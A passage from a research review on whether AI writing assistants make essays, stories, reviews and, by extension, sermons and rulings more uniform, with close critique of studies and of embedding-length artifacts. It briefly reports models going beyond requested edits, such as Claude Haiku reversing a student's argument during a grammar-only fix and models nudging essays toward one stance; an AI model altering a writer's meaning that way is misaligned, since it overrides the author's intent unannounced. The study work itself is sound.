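Here *s*ᵢ is the share of topic *i* in the speech and *r*ᵢ its share in the earlier speech. The novelty of a speech is its average surprise relative to a set number of speeches before it, and its transience is its average surprise relative to the same number after it. Resonance is novelty minus transience, and it is high when a speech differs from earlier ones and later speeches resemble it.

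Readings can take the place of topics. Suppose that sermons on the parable usually give 90% of their space to charity and 10% to the allegory, and one preacher reverses the proportions. The novelty of her sermon is 2.5 bits. If later sermons return to the usual mixture, her sermon's transience is also 2.5 bits and its resonance is 0. If they divide their space equally between the two readings, her sermon's transience is 0.5 bits and its resonance is 2.

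In the parliament, the radical Robespierre scored high on both novelty and resonance. The conservative Abbé Maury scored very low on novelty, but his resonance was higher than his novelty would predict, because he kept debates on their existing course. Barron and colleagues say they tracked patterns of word use, not the ideas behind them. A preacher who retold the parable in the vocabulary of emergency medicine would therefore score high on novelty, even if the sermon taught the same lesson in charity as Ryle's.

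Coded readings would solve that problem but create a technical one. If nobody has used a reading before, *r*ᵢ is zero and the formula gives infinity, and these new readings are the ones that matter most. Researchers can add a small amount to every share, or switch to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which stays finite. A simple list may work just as well. For each reading that first appears in one round of the lectionary, they would record whether anyone still preaches it three, six and nine years later. The samples from earlier rounds have to be large, or an allegory as old as Origen's could be counted as new because the first sample missed it.

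High resonance can accompany a loss of diversity. If a popular chatbot suggested the same unfamiliar reading to thousands of pastors, and they kept preaching it, the first of those sermons would score high on both novelty and resonance, but the effective number of readings would fall.

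## What experiments on AI-assisted writing found

Experiments can randomly assign people to write with or without a model. If the groups' texts then differ by more than chance would explain, the likely cause is the model rather than the kind of person who chooses to use one. Most participants in such experiments have written short essays or stories for pay, so the results mainly concern wording, arguments and opinions rather than interpretations of texts.

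### Why feedback tuning matters

In 2023, Padmakumar and He hired 38 freelancers, all native English speakers with experience in writing or copyediting. In each session a freelancer wrote three essays of about 300 words on different topics: one alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT. The order and the topics were random. The experiment produced 300 essays, ten per topic in each condition.

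Both models came from OpenAI. GPT-3 had only learned to continue text, while OpenAI had also trained InstructGPT on people's ratings of its answers, a step called feedback tuning. Both models are now outdated, but the difference between them still matters because later chatbots also go through feedback tuning. When writers pressed the tab key, they saw five continuations, which they could accept, edit or ignore. They accepted one about 70% of the time with either model, and roughly a third of the characters in the finished essays came from the model.

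Padmakumar and He found that people wrote significantly more similar essays with InstructGPT, but not with GPT-3. They compared the key points of essays on the same topic using Rouge-L, which measures shared word order. The average similarity was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT, which is 8% above the unaided figure. The share of unique key points fell modestly, from 0.98 to 0.95 at the strict setting for merging them and from 0.54 to 0.49 at the loose one.

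The software recorded every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could separate what people typed from the model's suggestions they accepted. The five-word phrases people typed themselves were as varied as those in the essays they wrote alone, and the key points they wrote themselves were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3. InstructGPT's suggestions were more repetitive, with an average similarity of 0.20 among the five continuations, against 0.11 for GPT-3. The loss of variety therefore came mostly from the sentences writers accepted. Padmakumar and He found this fairly reassuring but warned that people might start to write differently after using a model repeatedly.

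A model can also improve individual texts while making them more alike, as Doshi and Hauser reported for short stories in 2024. According to the summary in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026), judges considered stories by writers with access to AI-generated ideas more creative and better written than stories by people working alone, but the assisted stories were more similar to one another. Other researchers have since re-analysed the stories to check for the effect of text length.

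AI suggestions can also make writing from different communities more similar. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks about their own cultures, with and without suggestions from a model. The suggestions led the Indian participants to adopt Western styles and changed both what they wrote and how they wrote it. The Americans also gained more efficiency than the Indians. A study that measured only variety among the Indian writers could miss this loss of difference between the two groups.

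### Heavy use and neutral essays

None of these early results show whether a model changes the position a writer takes. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) measured positions directly in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked them to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 participants to write without a model and 55 to write on a page with a built-in chatbot, GPT-4o-mini, which they could use as they liked.

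Abdulhai and colleagues classed 28 of the 55 people with the chatbot as light users and 27 as heavy users. The light users said that less than 40% of their text came from the model, and their chat records supported this. Twelve of them refused to have the model generate any of their essay. GPT-4o labeled every essay as for, against or neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among the heavy users than among the people without a chatbot. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the two groups had the same underlying rate, though the paper gives p = 0.017 in one place and p < 0.036 in another.

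Participants were randomly assigned to have the chatbot or not, but those who had it chose how much to use it. The 68.9% therefore comes from a comparison between groups that were not randomly assigned. Suppose that 40% of all participants, including 22 of the 55 with the chatbot, had no firm opinion about money and would have written a neutral essay with or without help. People without an opinion might well be more willing to let the chatbot write the essay, so suppose that 18 of the 22 became heavy users. Two-thirds of the heavy users' essays would then be neutral, compared with 40% in the group without a chatbot, even though the chatbot had changed nobody's position.

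Comparing all 55 people with the 45 controls would test this explanation. In the invented example, only four of the 28 light users would write neutral essays, so the rate for the whole group would still be 40%. If the model had instead caused the entire rise, and light users wrote neutral essays as often as the controls, access to the chatbot would have increased neutral essays by about a third. The 68.9% figure is compatible with both patterns.

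GPT-4o's labels are another weak point. Heavy users' essays had about half as many pronouns as the control group's and cited statistics and expert opinion more often. GPT-4o could have labeled these impersonal essays neutral even where the writer's position was clear.

Even if the model did cause the shift, it would not necessarily mean less diversity. Suppose a fifth of the unaided essays were neutral and the rest were split equally between for and against. A 68.9% rise would bring the neutral share to about a third, and the effective number of positions would increase from 2.9 to 3.0. If half the unaided essays were neutral, the same relative rise would bring the neutral share to 84%, and the effective number would drop from 2.8 to 1.7. The three labels are also very coarse, since two neutral essays can disagree about when money helps.

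Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the controls rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays. On a map of the essays' embeddings, the heavy users' essays formed a small, separate cluster, while the light users' essays were mixed in with the controls'.

Light use could still change a claim. One light user wrote in a draft that money "is not needed for happiness". After two rounds of suggestions from the model, the final essay had "not strictly necessary" instead.

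### Editing a finished draft

Abdulhai and colleagues also tested models on existing drafts, so the results don't depend on which writers choose to rely on a model. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021 and revised after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, then compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

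The students' revisions moved their essays slightly, and in various directions, on a map of embeddings. All three models moved the essays further and in much the same direction. They also changed far more of the vocabulary than the students did. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the word frequencies of a draft and its revision was usually between 0.2 and 0.3 for students, and averaged 0.48 for Claude Haiku, which edited the least of the three models. Embeddings reflect both style and meaning, so the shared direction could be a shift toward one tone or toward one opinion.

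Some edits clearly changed an argument. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. The edit kept the conclusion that America isn't ready but added "until we can implement them efficiently". Abdulhai and colleagues say that the models often shifted essays toward support for self-driving cars, but they give examples rather than a count of changed conclusions.

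They also say that even requests for minimal edits led to large changes, but their instruction for this condition asked the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which is more than a minimal edit. The request to revise only the grammar had a much smaller effect. Without the expert comments, GPT-5-mini moved essays by 0.051 on the embedding measure with the grammar instruction and by 0.240 with the "minimal" one. A narrow request therefore preserved a draft fairly well, though the student whose comparison was reversed would still have needed to check the result.

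Inoshita and colleagues tested the wording of requests on a larger scale. They took 1,375 student essays about either car-free cities or the American Electoral College and had GPT-5-mini revise each one under three separate instructions: to improve the essay, to strengthen its argument with counterarguments and rebuttals while keeping the student's perspective, and to rewrite it in the model's own way. The change in the spread of GPT-5's scores depended partly on the instruction.

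| Change in variance from the students' essays | "Improve" | Strengthen the argument | Rewrite freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical connection between parts | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Plurality of perspectives | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The depth of the arguments became more uniform when the instruction was vague and much less uniform when it was specific. This happened on both topics. A vague request seems to bring every essay to the model's usual level, while a model asked for rebuttals has to build on whatever argument the student made.

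Some of the lost variance is no cause for regret. The essays became more alike in logical connection mainly because the disjointed ones improved. On a five-point scale, the weakest third rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07 under the "improve" instruction, and the strongest third from 3.49 to 4.12. The change in structural originality is more worrying. The 34 most original essays dropped from 2.86 to 2.05, although some of that fall may be regression to the mean.

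A score for depth or plurality also doesn't measure which argument an essay makes. If every student added the same two counterarguments, plurality scores could rise while the arguments became less varied across essays. The students took no part in the revision. In real use, they might reject a change that distorted their point, or go back to the model several times and let it change more.

### Two assistants in place of one

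If many people get similar suggestions because they use the same assistant, giving them a second one might help. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, using GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They randomly assigned participants to write alone, with one of the two assistants, or with both. Of the 419 people they recruited through Prolific, 247 produced two usable essays, one argumentative and one creative. Each essay took about five minutes.

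The assistants read the essay as it developed and gave comments of up to 50 words. When both were present, each had its own role; for an argumentative essay, one raised counterarguments and the other focused on logic and evidence. Kumar and colleagues then had GPT-5-mini extract the key points from every essay and averaged the similarity of the points' embeddings within each group.

The average was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The rise with one assistant is small but statistically significant (p = 0.033). The difference between one assistant and two is not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.065), so the evidence that two assistants preserve more diversity than one is weaker than the evidence that one assistant reduces it. Both kinds of help improved the essays, by 0.33 and 0.23 points on a five-point scale, and that difference could also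 be due to chance.

Even a clear result would not show that the second model made the difference, because the two assistants had specialized roles and the single assistant did not. Telling one chatbot to look for counterarguments might work as well as adding another. It might also be less tiring, since people with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused. One of them complained that the suggestions kept popping up and were distracting.

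Kumar and colleagues' result with one assistant also qualifies the earlier finding that only accepted text became more uniform. Their assistants mainly commented on people's writing, yet the key points became slightly more similar. Some participants may have pasted phrases from the comments into their essays. Others may have reworded ideas from the comments, which would be counted as the writer's contribution in a study of accepted text.

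The value of a second assistant depends on how much the available models differ, and they may be growing more alike. Patel and colleagues gave the same two sets of prompts to 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. One set came from the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for unusual uses of ordinary objects such as a shoe. The other consisted of 100 open-ended requests from users. The researchers grouped the models into nine successive periods and compared the answers of different providers' models within each period.

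The average embedding distance between answers on the Alternate Uses Task fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the real requests, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, mostly since 2025. To check whether the trend depended on a few models, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time using one randomly chosen model per provider in each period, and the distance declined every time.

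The larger decline may partly reflect the format of the answers. A model listed uses for each object, and Patel and colleagues computed one embedding for the whole list. Longer lists could look more alike because they have more room to overlap, and the analysis did not control for length. The variety of tasks makes the decline on real requests less open to this objection in one respect, but that decline is also much smaller.

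Patel and colleagues took only one answer per prompt from each model, so the figures measure how much models from different companies differ, not how much one model's answers vary when many people ask it the same question. The variation within one model matters most if all the pastors in a town use the same chatbot. If they use several, the decline suggests that switching between companies may protect variety less than it would have in 2023.

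### After the assistant is gone

A loss of variety that lasts only while people use a model would be easier to reverse than one that changes how they think. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports an experiment with 61 college students on whether such a loss persists after people stop using ChatGPT. Some students did creative tasks with ChatGPT over five days, while a control group worked without it. The researchers took ChatGPT away on the seventh day and tested the students again on the thirtieth. The students produced 3,302 ideas and 427 solutions to problems.

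The students who used ChatGPT performed better on each of the five days, but their performance returned to its starting level when they worked without it. Their ideas also grew more alike over the five days, and some of that similarity persisted after they stopped using ChatGPT.

The sample is small for such a striking conclusion. If the two groups were about equal, some thirty students had used ChatGPT. Each student's ideas were compared with those of everyone else in the group, so a few students who had settled on the same type of answer could noticeably raise the average similarity. A month is also short compared with a preacher's career, and it is unclear whether brainstorming habits carry over to interpreting a text one has studied for years.

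The persistence is compatible with the finding that people's own sentences stayed varied when they wrote with InstructGPT. Those writers used the model in separate short sessions, and Padmakumar and He examined what they typed while it was available. Several days of use could have an effect that writing one essay does not. If so, sermons by pastors who had stopped using AI would not be a reliable baseline, because the pastors might keep repeating lessons they first got from a chatbot.

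### What carries over to trained interpreters

Writing experience does not seem to be enough to prevent homogenization, since Padmakumar and He found it among experienced writers. The basic cause is that many people accept similar suggestions from the same model, which can happen whatever their level of skill.

Expert readers whose colleagues are watching may be more careful. Abdulhai and colleagues looked for evidence of this in peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. The organizers had banned reviewers from generating reviews with AI, and senior colleagues could see the reviewers' names. Detection software nevertheless flagged 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. For each of about 9,000 papers, the researchers compared one flagged review with one that the software classed as human-written.

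AI-generated and human reviews of the same papers reflected different standards. The AI-generated reviews listed lack of clarity as a weakness 58% less often and praised reproducibility more than twice as often. Their average score was 4.43, against 4.13 for human reviews. (The abstract gives the difference as a full point, but these averages differ by only 0.3.) Deciding what to value in a paper is closer to interpretation than writing about money and happiness is. But reviewers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and those who broke the rule may already have been less careful readers. Still, some reviewers handed over the work despite their expertise and the risk of embarrassment.

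The result about neutral essays is harder to apply to court rulings and sermons. A participant on Prolific loses nothing by concluding that money sometimes helps. A judge has to decide the case, so any move toward neutrality would have to appear in the reasons for the ruling, perhaps as blander arguments for the same result. A preacher has more freedom, and can describe both Zimmermann's and Levine's readings of the Good Samaritan without recommending either. If many preachers did so, more sermons would mention each reading but fewer would defend one.

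Trained interpreters also bring more of their own material to the model. A rabbi may ask for objections to an argument she has already drawn from the Talmud, and a lawyer may paste in the precedents for his client's side. Inoshita and colleagues' results suggest that specific requests like these can preserve differences, at least in the depth of arguments, that a request to "improve this" would reduce. Interpreters can also check the model's suggestions against a commentary. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, people in the group without a chatbot could not use the internet either.

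The experiments also ended when participants handed in their texts. In court, opposing counsel can attack a reading and a higher court can reject it. Scholars review one another's commentaries, and a congregation may object to a sermon. Such criticism could remove a model's stock suggestions before they spread, or it could favor them if critics treat familiar readings as safe. An experiment with judges in Pakistan comes closer to these working conditions than an essay-writing task on Prolific.

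## How text length, topic and authorship can look like convergence

In an experiment, people with and without a model write at the same time and on the same topics. A study that compares texts from before and after ChatGPT's release can't hold these conditions constant. Over several years, people may start writing longer or shorter texts, the news changes, and some writers leave while others arrive. Any of these changes can raise the measured similarity of a pool of texts even if nobody has changed their mind.

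### A finding that its author withdrew

Liu (2026), in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization and Shared Language Technology*, examined two political forums on Reddit, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. Users label themselves with a political identity, so Liu could sort about six million comments from 2019 to 2025 into left and right. For each group and month, Liu computed *H*, the mean pairwise similarity of the comments' embeddings from the model DeBERTa-v3.

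Among right-wing users of r/AskConservatives, *H* had been falling by about 0.0005 a month, so their comments seemed to be growing more varied. Liu used an interrupted time series, which extends the earlier trend past a known date and checks whether later values depart from it. At ChatGPT's release, *H* was 0.0081 above the extended trend (p < 0.001). Left-wing users of r/AskALiberal showed no such break. Liu concluded that conservative discourse had homogenized and progressive discourse had not, although *H* had not risen among the conservatives but had declined more slowly.

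Liu found the break again with several other statistical designs and with daily and weekly data, but two further checks gave reason to doubt it. When Liu moved the date of the break to each of 2,377 days, about half produced a larger shift than the day of ChatGPT's release. The break also disappeared when Liu allowed the trend to curve freely before and after the release. Liu took this to mean that AI's influence had built up gradually.

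Later the same year, Liu and Shu re-analyzed the comments and rejected the original conclusion. Right-wing comments in r/AskConservatives averaged 109 words in 2019 and only 61 in 2022, after which their length stabilized. *H* fell while the comments were getting shorter and leveled off when their length did. Liu's various designs produced consistent results because they all relied on the same measure, which mostly tracked length.

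### Why longer texts look more alike

DeBERTa was not trained to judge whether two texts are similar, and its embeddings point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated comments get a high similarity. Each embedding has a large component in that direction, which nearly all texts share, and a smaller component specific to the text.

Liu computed each comment's embedding by averaging the vectors that DeBERTa produced for its words. Averaging preserves the part that the vectors share, but the parts specific to each word point in different directions and partly cancel out. They cancel more in longer comments, so the embeddings of those comments lie closer to the axis.

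A simplified case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that every word's vector combines the same shared part with a specific part of equal length, and that all the specific parts are at right angles to the shared part and to one another. Two comments of *k* words each then have the similarity

$$\cos = \frac{k}{k+1}$$

which is 0.91 for ten words and 0.99 for 150, even if the comments have no word or idea in common. In real comments the effect is weaker, because words on the same topic have related vectors that don't cancel as well.

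Liu and Shu measured the effect by cutting each of 20,000 comments of at least 150 words to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words, so the authors and topics were the same at every length. *H* rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150, an increase about eight times as large as the break Liu originally reported.

They repeated the test with BGE and mpnet, two models trained to judge sentence similarity. With BGE, *H* rose even more, from 0.452 to 0.612. With mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 and followed no steady pattern. Training for similarity therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is safe to use on texts of different lengths.

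Researchers disagree about the cause. *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models* (2024) attributes the crowding to length. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that the main cause is averaging over varied content, and that long texts are affected more because their content tends to vary more. But an experiment by Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, suggests that length alone can matter for some models. Repeating the questions "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" 100 times each raised the similarity between them from 0.06 to 0.42 without adding any content.

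The disagreement matters for sermons because a preacher's drafts can change in focus without changing in length. If Gao and colleagues are right, a sermon that covers five subjects will lie closer to the axis than an equally long one on a single subject. A chatbot that helped preachers stay on one subject could then lower *H* and make the sermons seem more varied. Comparing sermons of equal length would not remove that error.

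### How a change in length becomes a false break

If a series falls steeply and then flattens, a straight line fitted to it will still slope downward. Once the line extends past the fitted years, the flat series lies above it, and the gap looks like a sudden rise. Liu and Shu reproduced this error with two artificial groups whose comments came from the same pool. In one group, comment length fell by 30% over the first two years and then stayed level, while in the other it never changed. Neither group changed in December 2022, but the analysis found a significant break at that date in 55% of runs with DeBERTa and 70% with BGE.

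To find out how much of the real result was due to length, they replaced every comment with a random one of similar length from any group and any month, then repeated the analysis. This length placebo kept each month's mix of lengths but removed any connection with its users, politics or topics. In the real data, the break among conservatives exceeded the one among progressives by 0.0089. Over fifty runs, the placebo gave an average difference of 0.0072, or 81% of the real one.

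One weakness of the placebo is that people may use short comments for different purposes than long ones. Liu and Shu therefore also built artificial months by cutting a single set of 8,000 long comments to match the lengths in the real data. These months reproduced 78% of the difference.

Their preferred correction sorts the comments into five bands by word count, computes *H* within each band and averages the results. With this measure, the difference between conservatives and progressives was no longer significant under any of the three models. Liu's original series also gave no significant difference if the trend began in 2021, after most of the decline in length, instead of 2019.

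This is good evidence against a break specific to conservatives, but weaker evidence that nothing converged. When Liu and Shu used the corrected measure and a trend from 2021–22, all four combinations of forum and political side later had a higher *H* than the trend predicted, and right-wing users of r/AskConservatives showed the smallest departure. But the prediction extends a two-year trend over the next three years, so the departures may only mean that the trend didn't last.

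### The same error in other studies

Liu and Shu then sampled 575,000 answers, posted between January 2018 and March 2024, from eight sites on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where text length had changed in the opposite direction. On two technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, *H* measured with DeBERTa rose clearly after ChatGPT's release, by about 1.6 standard deviations of each site's monthly values. With the placebo, it rose more, by 1.9 standard deviations on one site and 2.1 on the other. The average answer had grown from 103 to 109 words on Super User and from 95 to 110 on Unix & Linux.

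A researcher can't safely guess the direction of the error from the change in length. On Stack Exchange, *H* rose with length under DeBERTa and fell with length under mpnet for answers of up to about 40 words. It hardly changed under BGE, though BGE had been very sensitive to length on Reddit.

Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies that measure homogenization or diversity with embeddings and rated ten as having at least a medium risk of this error.

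| Type of embedding model | Studies at risk: comparisons at one time | Studies at risk: comparisons over time |
|---|---|---|
| Language model not trained for similarity | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Commercial embedding service | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Model trained for sentence similarity | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Other or unclear | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |

The safest designs compare groups at a single point in time and use a model trained for similarity. Liu and Shu judged half of the twelve comparisons over time to be at risk of this error, including Patel and colleagues' study of whether language models are growing more alike. They could not confirm that any of the twelve had adjusted the similarity scores for length. A high risk rating means that the conditions for the error are present, but the result may still be right.

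Liu's study and the re-analysis are both recent preprints. The texts that showed no homogenization after correcting for length all came from two political forums and eight question-and-answer sites. Sermons and court rulings have different authors, audiences and rules, so the interpretations in them could have converged even if Reddit comments did not.

### When the usual correction reverses a real effect

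Researchers often try to correct for the narrow cone by centering, which means subtracting the average embedding of the whole pool from each text's embedding. They then rescale each resulting vector to length 1. Similarity can still depend heavily on text length after this correction. When Liu and Shu centered the DeBERTa embeddings of their shortened comments, the similarity was 0.34 at ten words, 0.03 at forty and 0.32 at 150.

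Renormalizing can also hide a real difference between groups. For example, two AI-assisted stories might each lie one step from the pool's average in opposite directions, which puts them two steps apart. Two unaided stories might each lie ten steps from the average at right angles to each other, which puts them about fourteen steps apart. The AI-assisted stories are much closer together, but renormalizing discards each story's distance from the average and keeps only its direction. The AI-assisted pair then has a similarity of −1 and the unaided pair a similarity of 0, so the unaided stories look more alike.

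Liu and Shu found this reversal in the short stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment. Without centering, stories by writers who had seen one AI idea were more alike than unaided stories under all three embedding models, by 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations. After centering and renormalizing, they appeared less alike under all three, by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations. The AI-assisted stories were closer to the pool's average, and renormalizing removed that difference.

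Measuring each story's squared distance from the average of the other stories in its group avoids the problem, because this measure requires no renormalizing and is unaffected by centering. By this measure, Liu and Shu again found that the AI-assisted stories were more alike. Length may explain a little of that effect, since the AI-assisted stories were 10–17% longer. When they controlled for length under DeBERTa, the effect was smaller and borderline significant (p = 0.06).

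### Shared news without shared opinions

Two people who disagree about a president's impeachment will both write about votes, evidence and the Senate, so their comments will resemble each other more than comments on unrelated subjects. Liu and Shu looked for this effect around 30 US political events they had chosen in advance. Similarity between comments in different discussion threads rose by 1.3 to 2.1 times its typical weekly deviation in the week of an event and the week after, but the rise was gone by the sixth week.

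The increase came almost entirely from the week's dominant topic. When Liu and Shu removed the main direction of that week's embeddings, which they took to represent the topic, the remaining similarity did not rise. Similarity among replies to the same post, which already shared a topic, did not rise either. A before-and-after study can easily mistake the effect of news for an effect of AI. In r/AskALiberal, the largest spike came in the week of October 7, 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel, and the next largest came in the summer and autumn of 2024. All of these spikes followed ChatGPT's release.

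The lectionary keeps the biblical passage the same for sermons, but the news still changes. If a mass shooting happened a few days before one Good Samaritan Sunday, many preachers might mention it, and their sermons would be more alike even if some defended Zimmermann's reading and others Levine's. Court opinions can also become more alike when a new statute or an economic crisis brings many similar cases.

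Removing the main direction from a pool of sermons on one passage would be risky. The direction might represent the news, but it might equally represent a reading most preachers had adopted. In that case, removing it would hide the convergence the researcher was looking for. Liu and Shu present their method as a demonstration of the problem, not a solution.

### New writers or changed writers

Suppose four of ten preachers retire, and their replacements all come from one seminary and preach Ryle's lesson in charity. Interpretive diversity may fall even though no preacher has changed their interpretation. The loss is real for the tradition, but attributing it to chatbots would be wrong if the seminary had taught that lesson for decades.

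Liu tried to separate the two kinds of change by repeating the analysis with only those users who had commented both before and after ChatGPT's release. The break disappeared, and Liu inferred that the community's range of acceptable arguments had narrowed and that newcomers then wrote within it. The re-analysis found that the two results were not on the same scale. For the long-standing users, Liu had used the embedding of a single marker at the start of each comment, whereas the main result used the average over all its words. The corrected measure removed the difference Liu had tried to explain, since neither the long-standing users nor the group as a whole showed a significant break.

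Membership had nevertheless changed a lot. In r/AskConservatives, people who first commented after December 2022 wrote 73% of the later comments. Their comments were slightly more alike than those of long-standing users in the same month. In another study, a large influx of such users could easily look like a change in how people write.

The earlier trend toward variety was also largely due to changes in composition. Even after correcting for length, *H* fell by 0.0056 among right-wing users of r/AskConservatives between 2019–20 and 2021–22. Less than a third of that decline came from unrelated comments becoming less alike. The rest came from comments becoming less concentrated among a few prolific users and busy threads, which had produced many similar pairs.

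One real convergence also happened before ChatGPT. Using the corrected measure, Liu and Shu found that the distance between the average left-wing and right-wing comment in r/AskConservatives shrank by almost 90% between 2019 and 2022, then stayed level. Researchers who compared only 2019 with 2025 might have attributed the change to AI, even though it ended before most people had used a chatbot. Liu and Shu could not tell how much of the change came from existing users and how much from newcomers.

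In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) held both topic and authorship steady when studying code from contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to solve the same data problem. Burtch compared each entry only with others in the same contest, which kept the topic constant, and then repeated the analysis for contestants who had taken part before ChatGPT's release. Their code still became more similar in its literal wording, but Burtch found no significant change in their approach to the problem.

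Burtch's average distance uses centering and renormalizing, so the result about approach needs checking with a second measure. Burtch also calculated, without renormalizing, how many independent directions a contest's entries varied along, and again found a decline only in wording. This measure depends on each direction's share of the variation, so it would stay the same if every entry moved halfway toward the contest's average. It therefore can't rule out every kind of convergence in approach.

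### Checks for sermons and rulings

Before comparing years, researchers should test how the embedding model handles their kind of text. Liu and Shu recommend reporting the average similarity of random pairs and using several models trained for similarity. For sermons, a researcher could cut the same 500 manuscripts to 300, 600 and 1,200 words and see how much *H* changes. The model's input limit also matters. Liu's program read at most the first 256 tokens, or word pieces, of each comment. In a typical sermon, that would cover little more than the introduction.

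The main analysis should therefore control for length. Researchers can compare sermons of similar length, using the same word-count bands every year, and analyze two-page orders separately from fifty-page judgments. They should use a measure that doesn't require renormalizing, such as the squared distance from the group's average. If centered and uncentered measures give opposite results, Liu and Shu recommend reporting both and finding out why before choosing one.

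The length placebo needs no new embeddings, so it takes little computation. A researcher would replace each sermon on the Good Samaritan with a random sermon of equal length, on any passage and from any year, then repeat the analysis. If the replacement sermons show the same rise in similarity, length is enough to explain it. Very long rulings may be harder to test this way because an archive may contain too few of similar length.

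To control for topic, researchers should compare sermons on the same passage, and rulings on the same provision in similar cases. They can also record which sermons mention a major news event and repeat the comparison without those sermons. To control for authorship, they can follow the same preachers and judges throughout the period, report newcomers separately, and limit how many texts each author contributes.

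Finally, Liu and Shu recommend trying several starting years and testing how often the method detects a break that isn't there. In their simulations with no change in length and no real effect, the time-series test still found a significant break in 10–15% of runs, instead of the expected 5%. Researchers with an archive of older sermons could run a similar test by pretending that ChatGPT came out in 2015 and checking whether their method finds a break there.

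## Published writing before and after ChatGPT

Experiments can show what a model does to a text, but not how many people use models or how much of the output they keep. Several teams have therefore compared stories, news articles and academic papers from before and after ChatGPT's release. Some found writing had become more uniform, while others found vocabulary had become more varied. Both findings can be true because the teams measured different things.

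### Stories, abstracts and local news

The largest comparison comes from Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*. The team includes all three authors of the opinion article on homogenization. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in August 2026, with three studies, seven datasets and more than 880,000 texts. (An earlier abstract of *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* mentions four studies, possibly because the first of the three has two parts.)

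Sourati and colleagues collected 318,490 stories from a Reddit creative writing forum, 80,238 computer science abstracts from the online archive arXiv, and 379,583 articles from Patch, a network of local news sites in the United States. The stories and abstracts run from January 2018 to November 2024, and the news articles end a year earlier. The researchers scored each text on five features. Four describe vocabulary, such as the type-token ratio and the number of words that occur only once, and the fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated the variance of each feature among each month's texts and averaged the results. A low variance means the texts are about equally complex, whatever their subjects.

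The variance fell in all three collections after ChatGPT's release. Among the abstracts, it had been falling since 2018 and then fell almost three times as fast. Among the stories, it had shown no significant trend before the release and began to decline afterwards. On Reddit, the statistical model supports a gradual decline over the two years after the release. Its estimate for the moment of release is a small rise that could be due to chance (p = 0.10), so it doesn't support the sharp drop that Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, where they redrew the monthly figures.

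Only the Patch news articles show an immediate drop, which makes AI a less likely cause because reporters would have needed time to adopt it. A change in the site's contributors or publishing software could also have produced a sudden drop. Sourati and colleagues suggest that editorial standards partly protected the news from AI, but they chose Patch because its articles are less regulated than those of larger outlets.

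To link the declines to AI, the researchers ran every text through Binoculars, a detector that flags text unusually predictable to a language model. They then tested whether the share of flagged texts in earlier months helped predict the variance. It did for the abstracts (p = 0.036) and the stories (p = 0.002), but not for the news.

The result for the stories is weaker than its p-value suggests. The test predicted each month from the previous 20 months of both series, which is a lot to estimate from 83 months of data. ChatGPT was not yet available in 59 of those months, so most of the detector's flags were probably errors. Wu and colleagues also warn that timing alone can't establish a cause and that a detector's label isn't proof of who wrote a text.

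Text length is another possible problem. At least three of the five features, including the type-token ratio, depend on it, and the description of the measure includes no correction for it. If abstracts became more uniform in length, the variance of these features would fall even if nobody's style had changed.

### What rewriting did to the same kinds of text

The second part of the study avoids most of these problems because it compares each text with a rewritten version of itself. Sourati and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, with ordinary instructions such as to rephrase the text or improve its grammar. They report that rewriting reduced the variance of complexity by 21–50%.

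The results were less uniform than that range implies. For two of the instructions, the paper gives separate figures for each model and type of text, and variance fell significantly in ten of the twelve comparisons. When Gemini rephrased the stories, variance fell by 16%, which could have been due to chance. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar and syntax of the abstracts, variance rose by 23%, but the rise was significant in only one of the two statistical tests.

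Sourati and colleagues also used embeddings to compare the content of each original and its rewritten version, and 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a Nature Asia press release about the study, accordingly describes writing as growing more similar "without changing the overall meaning".

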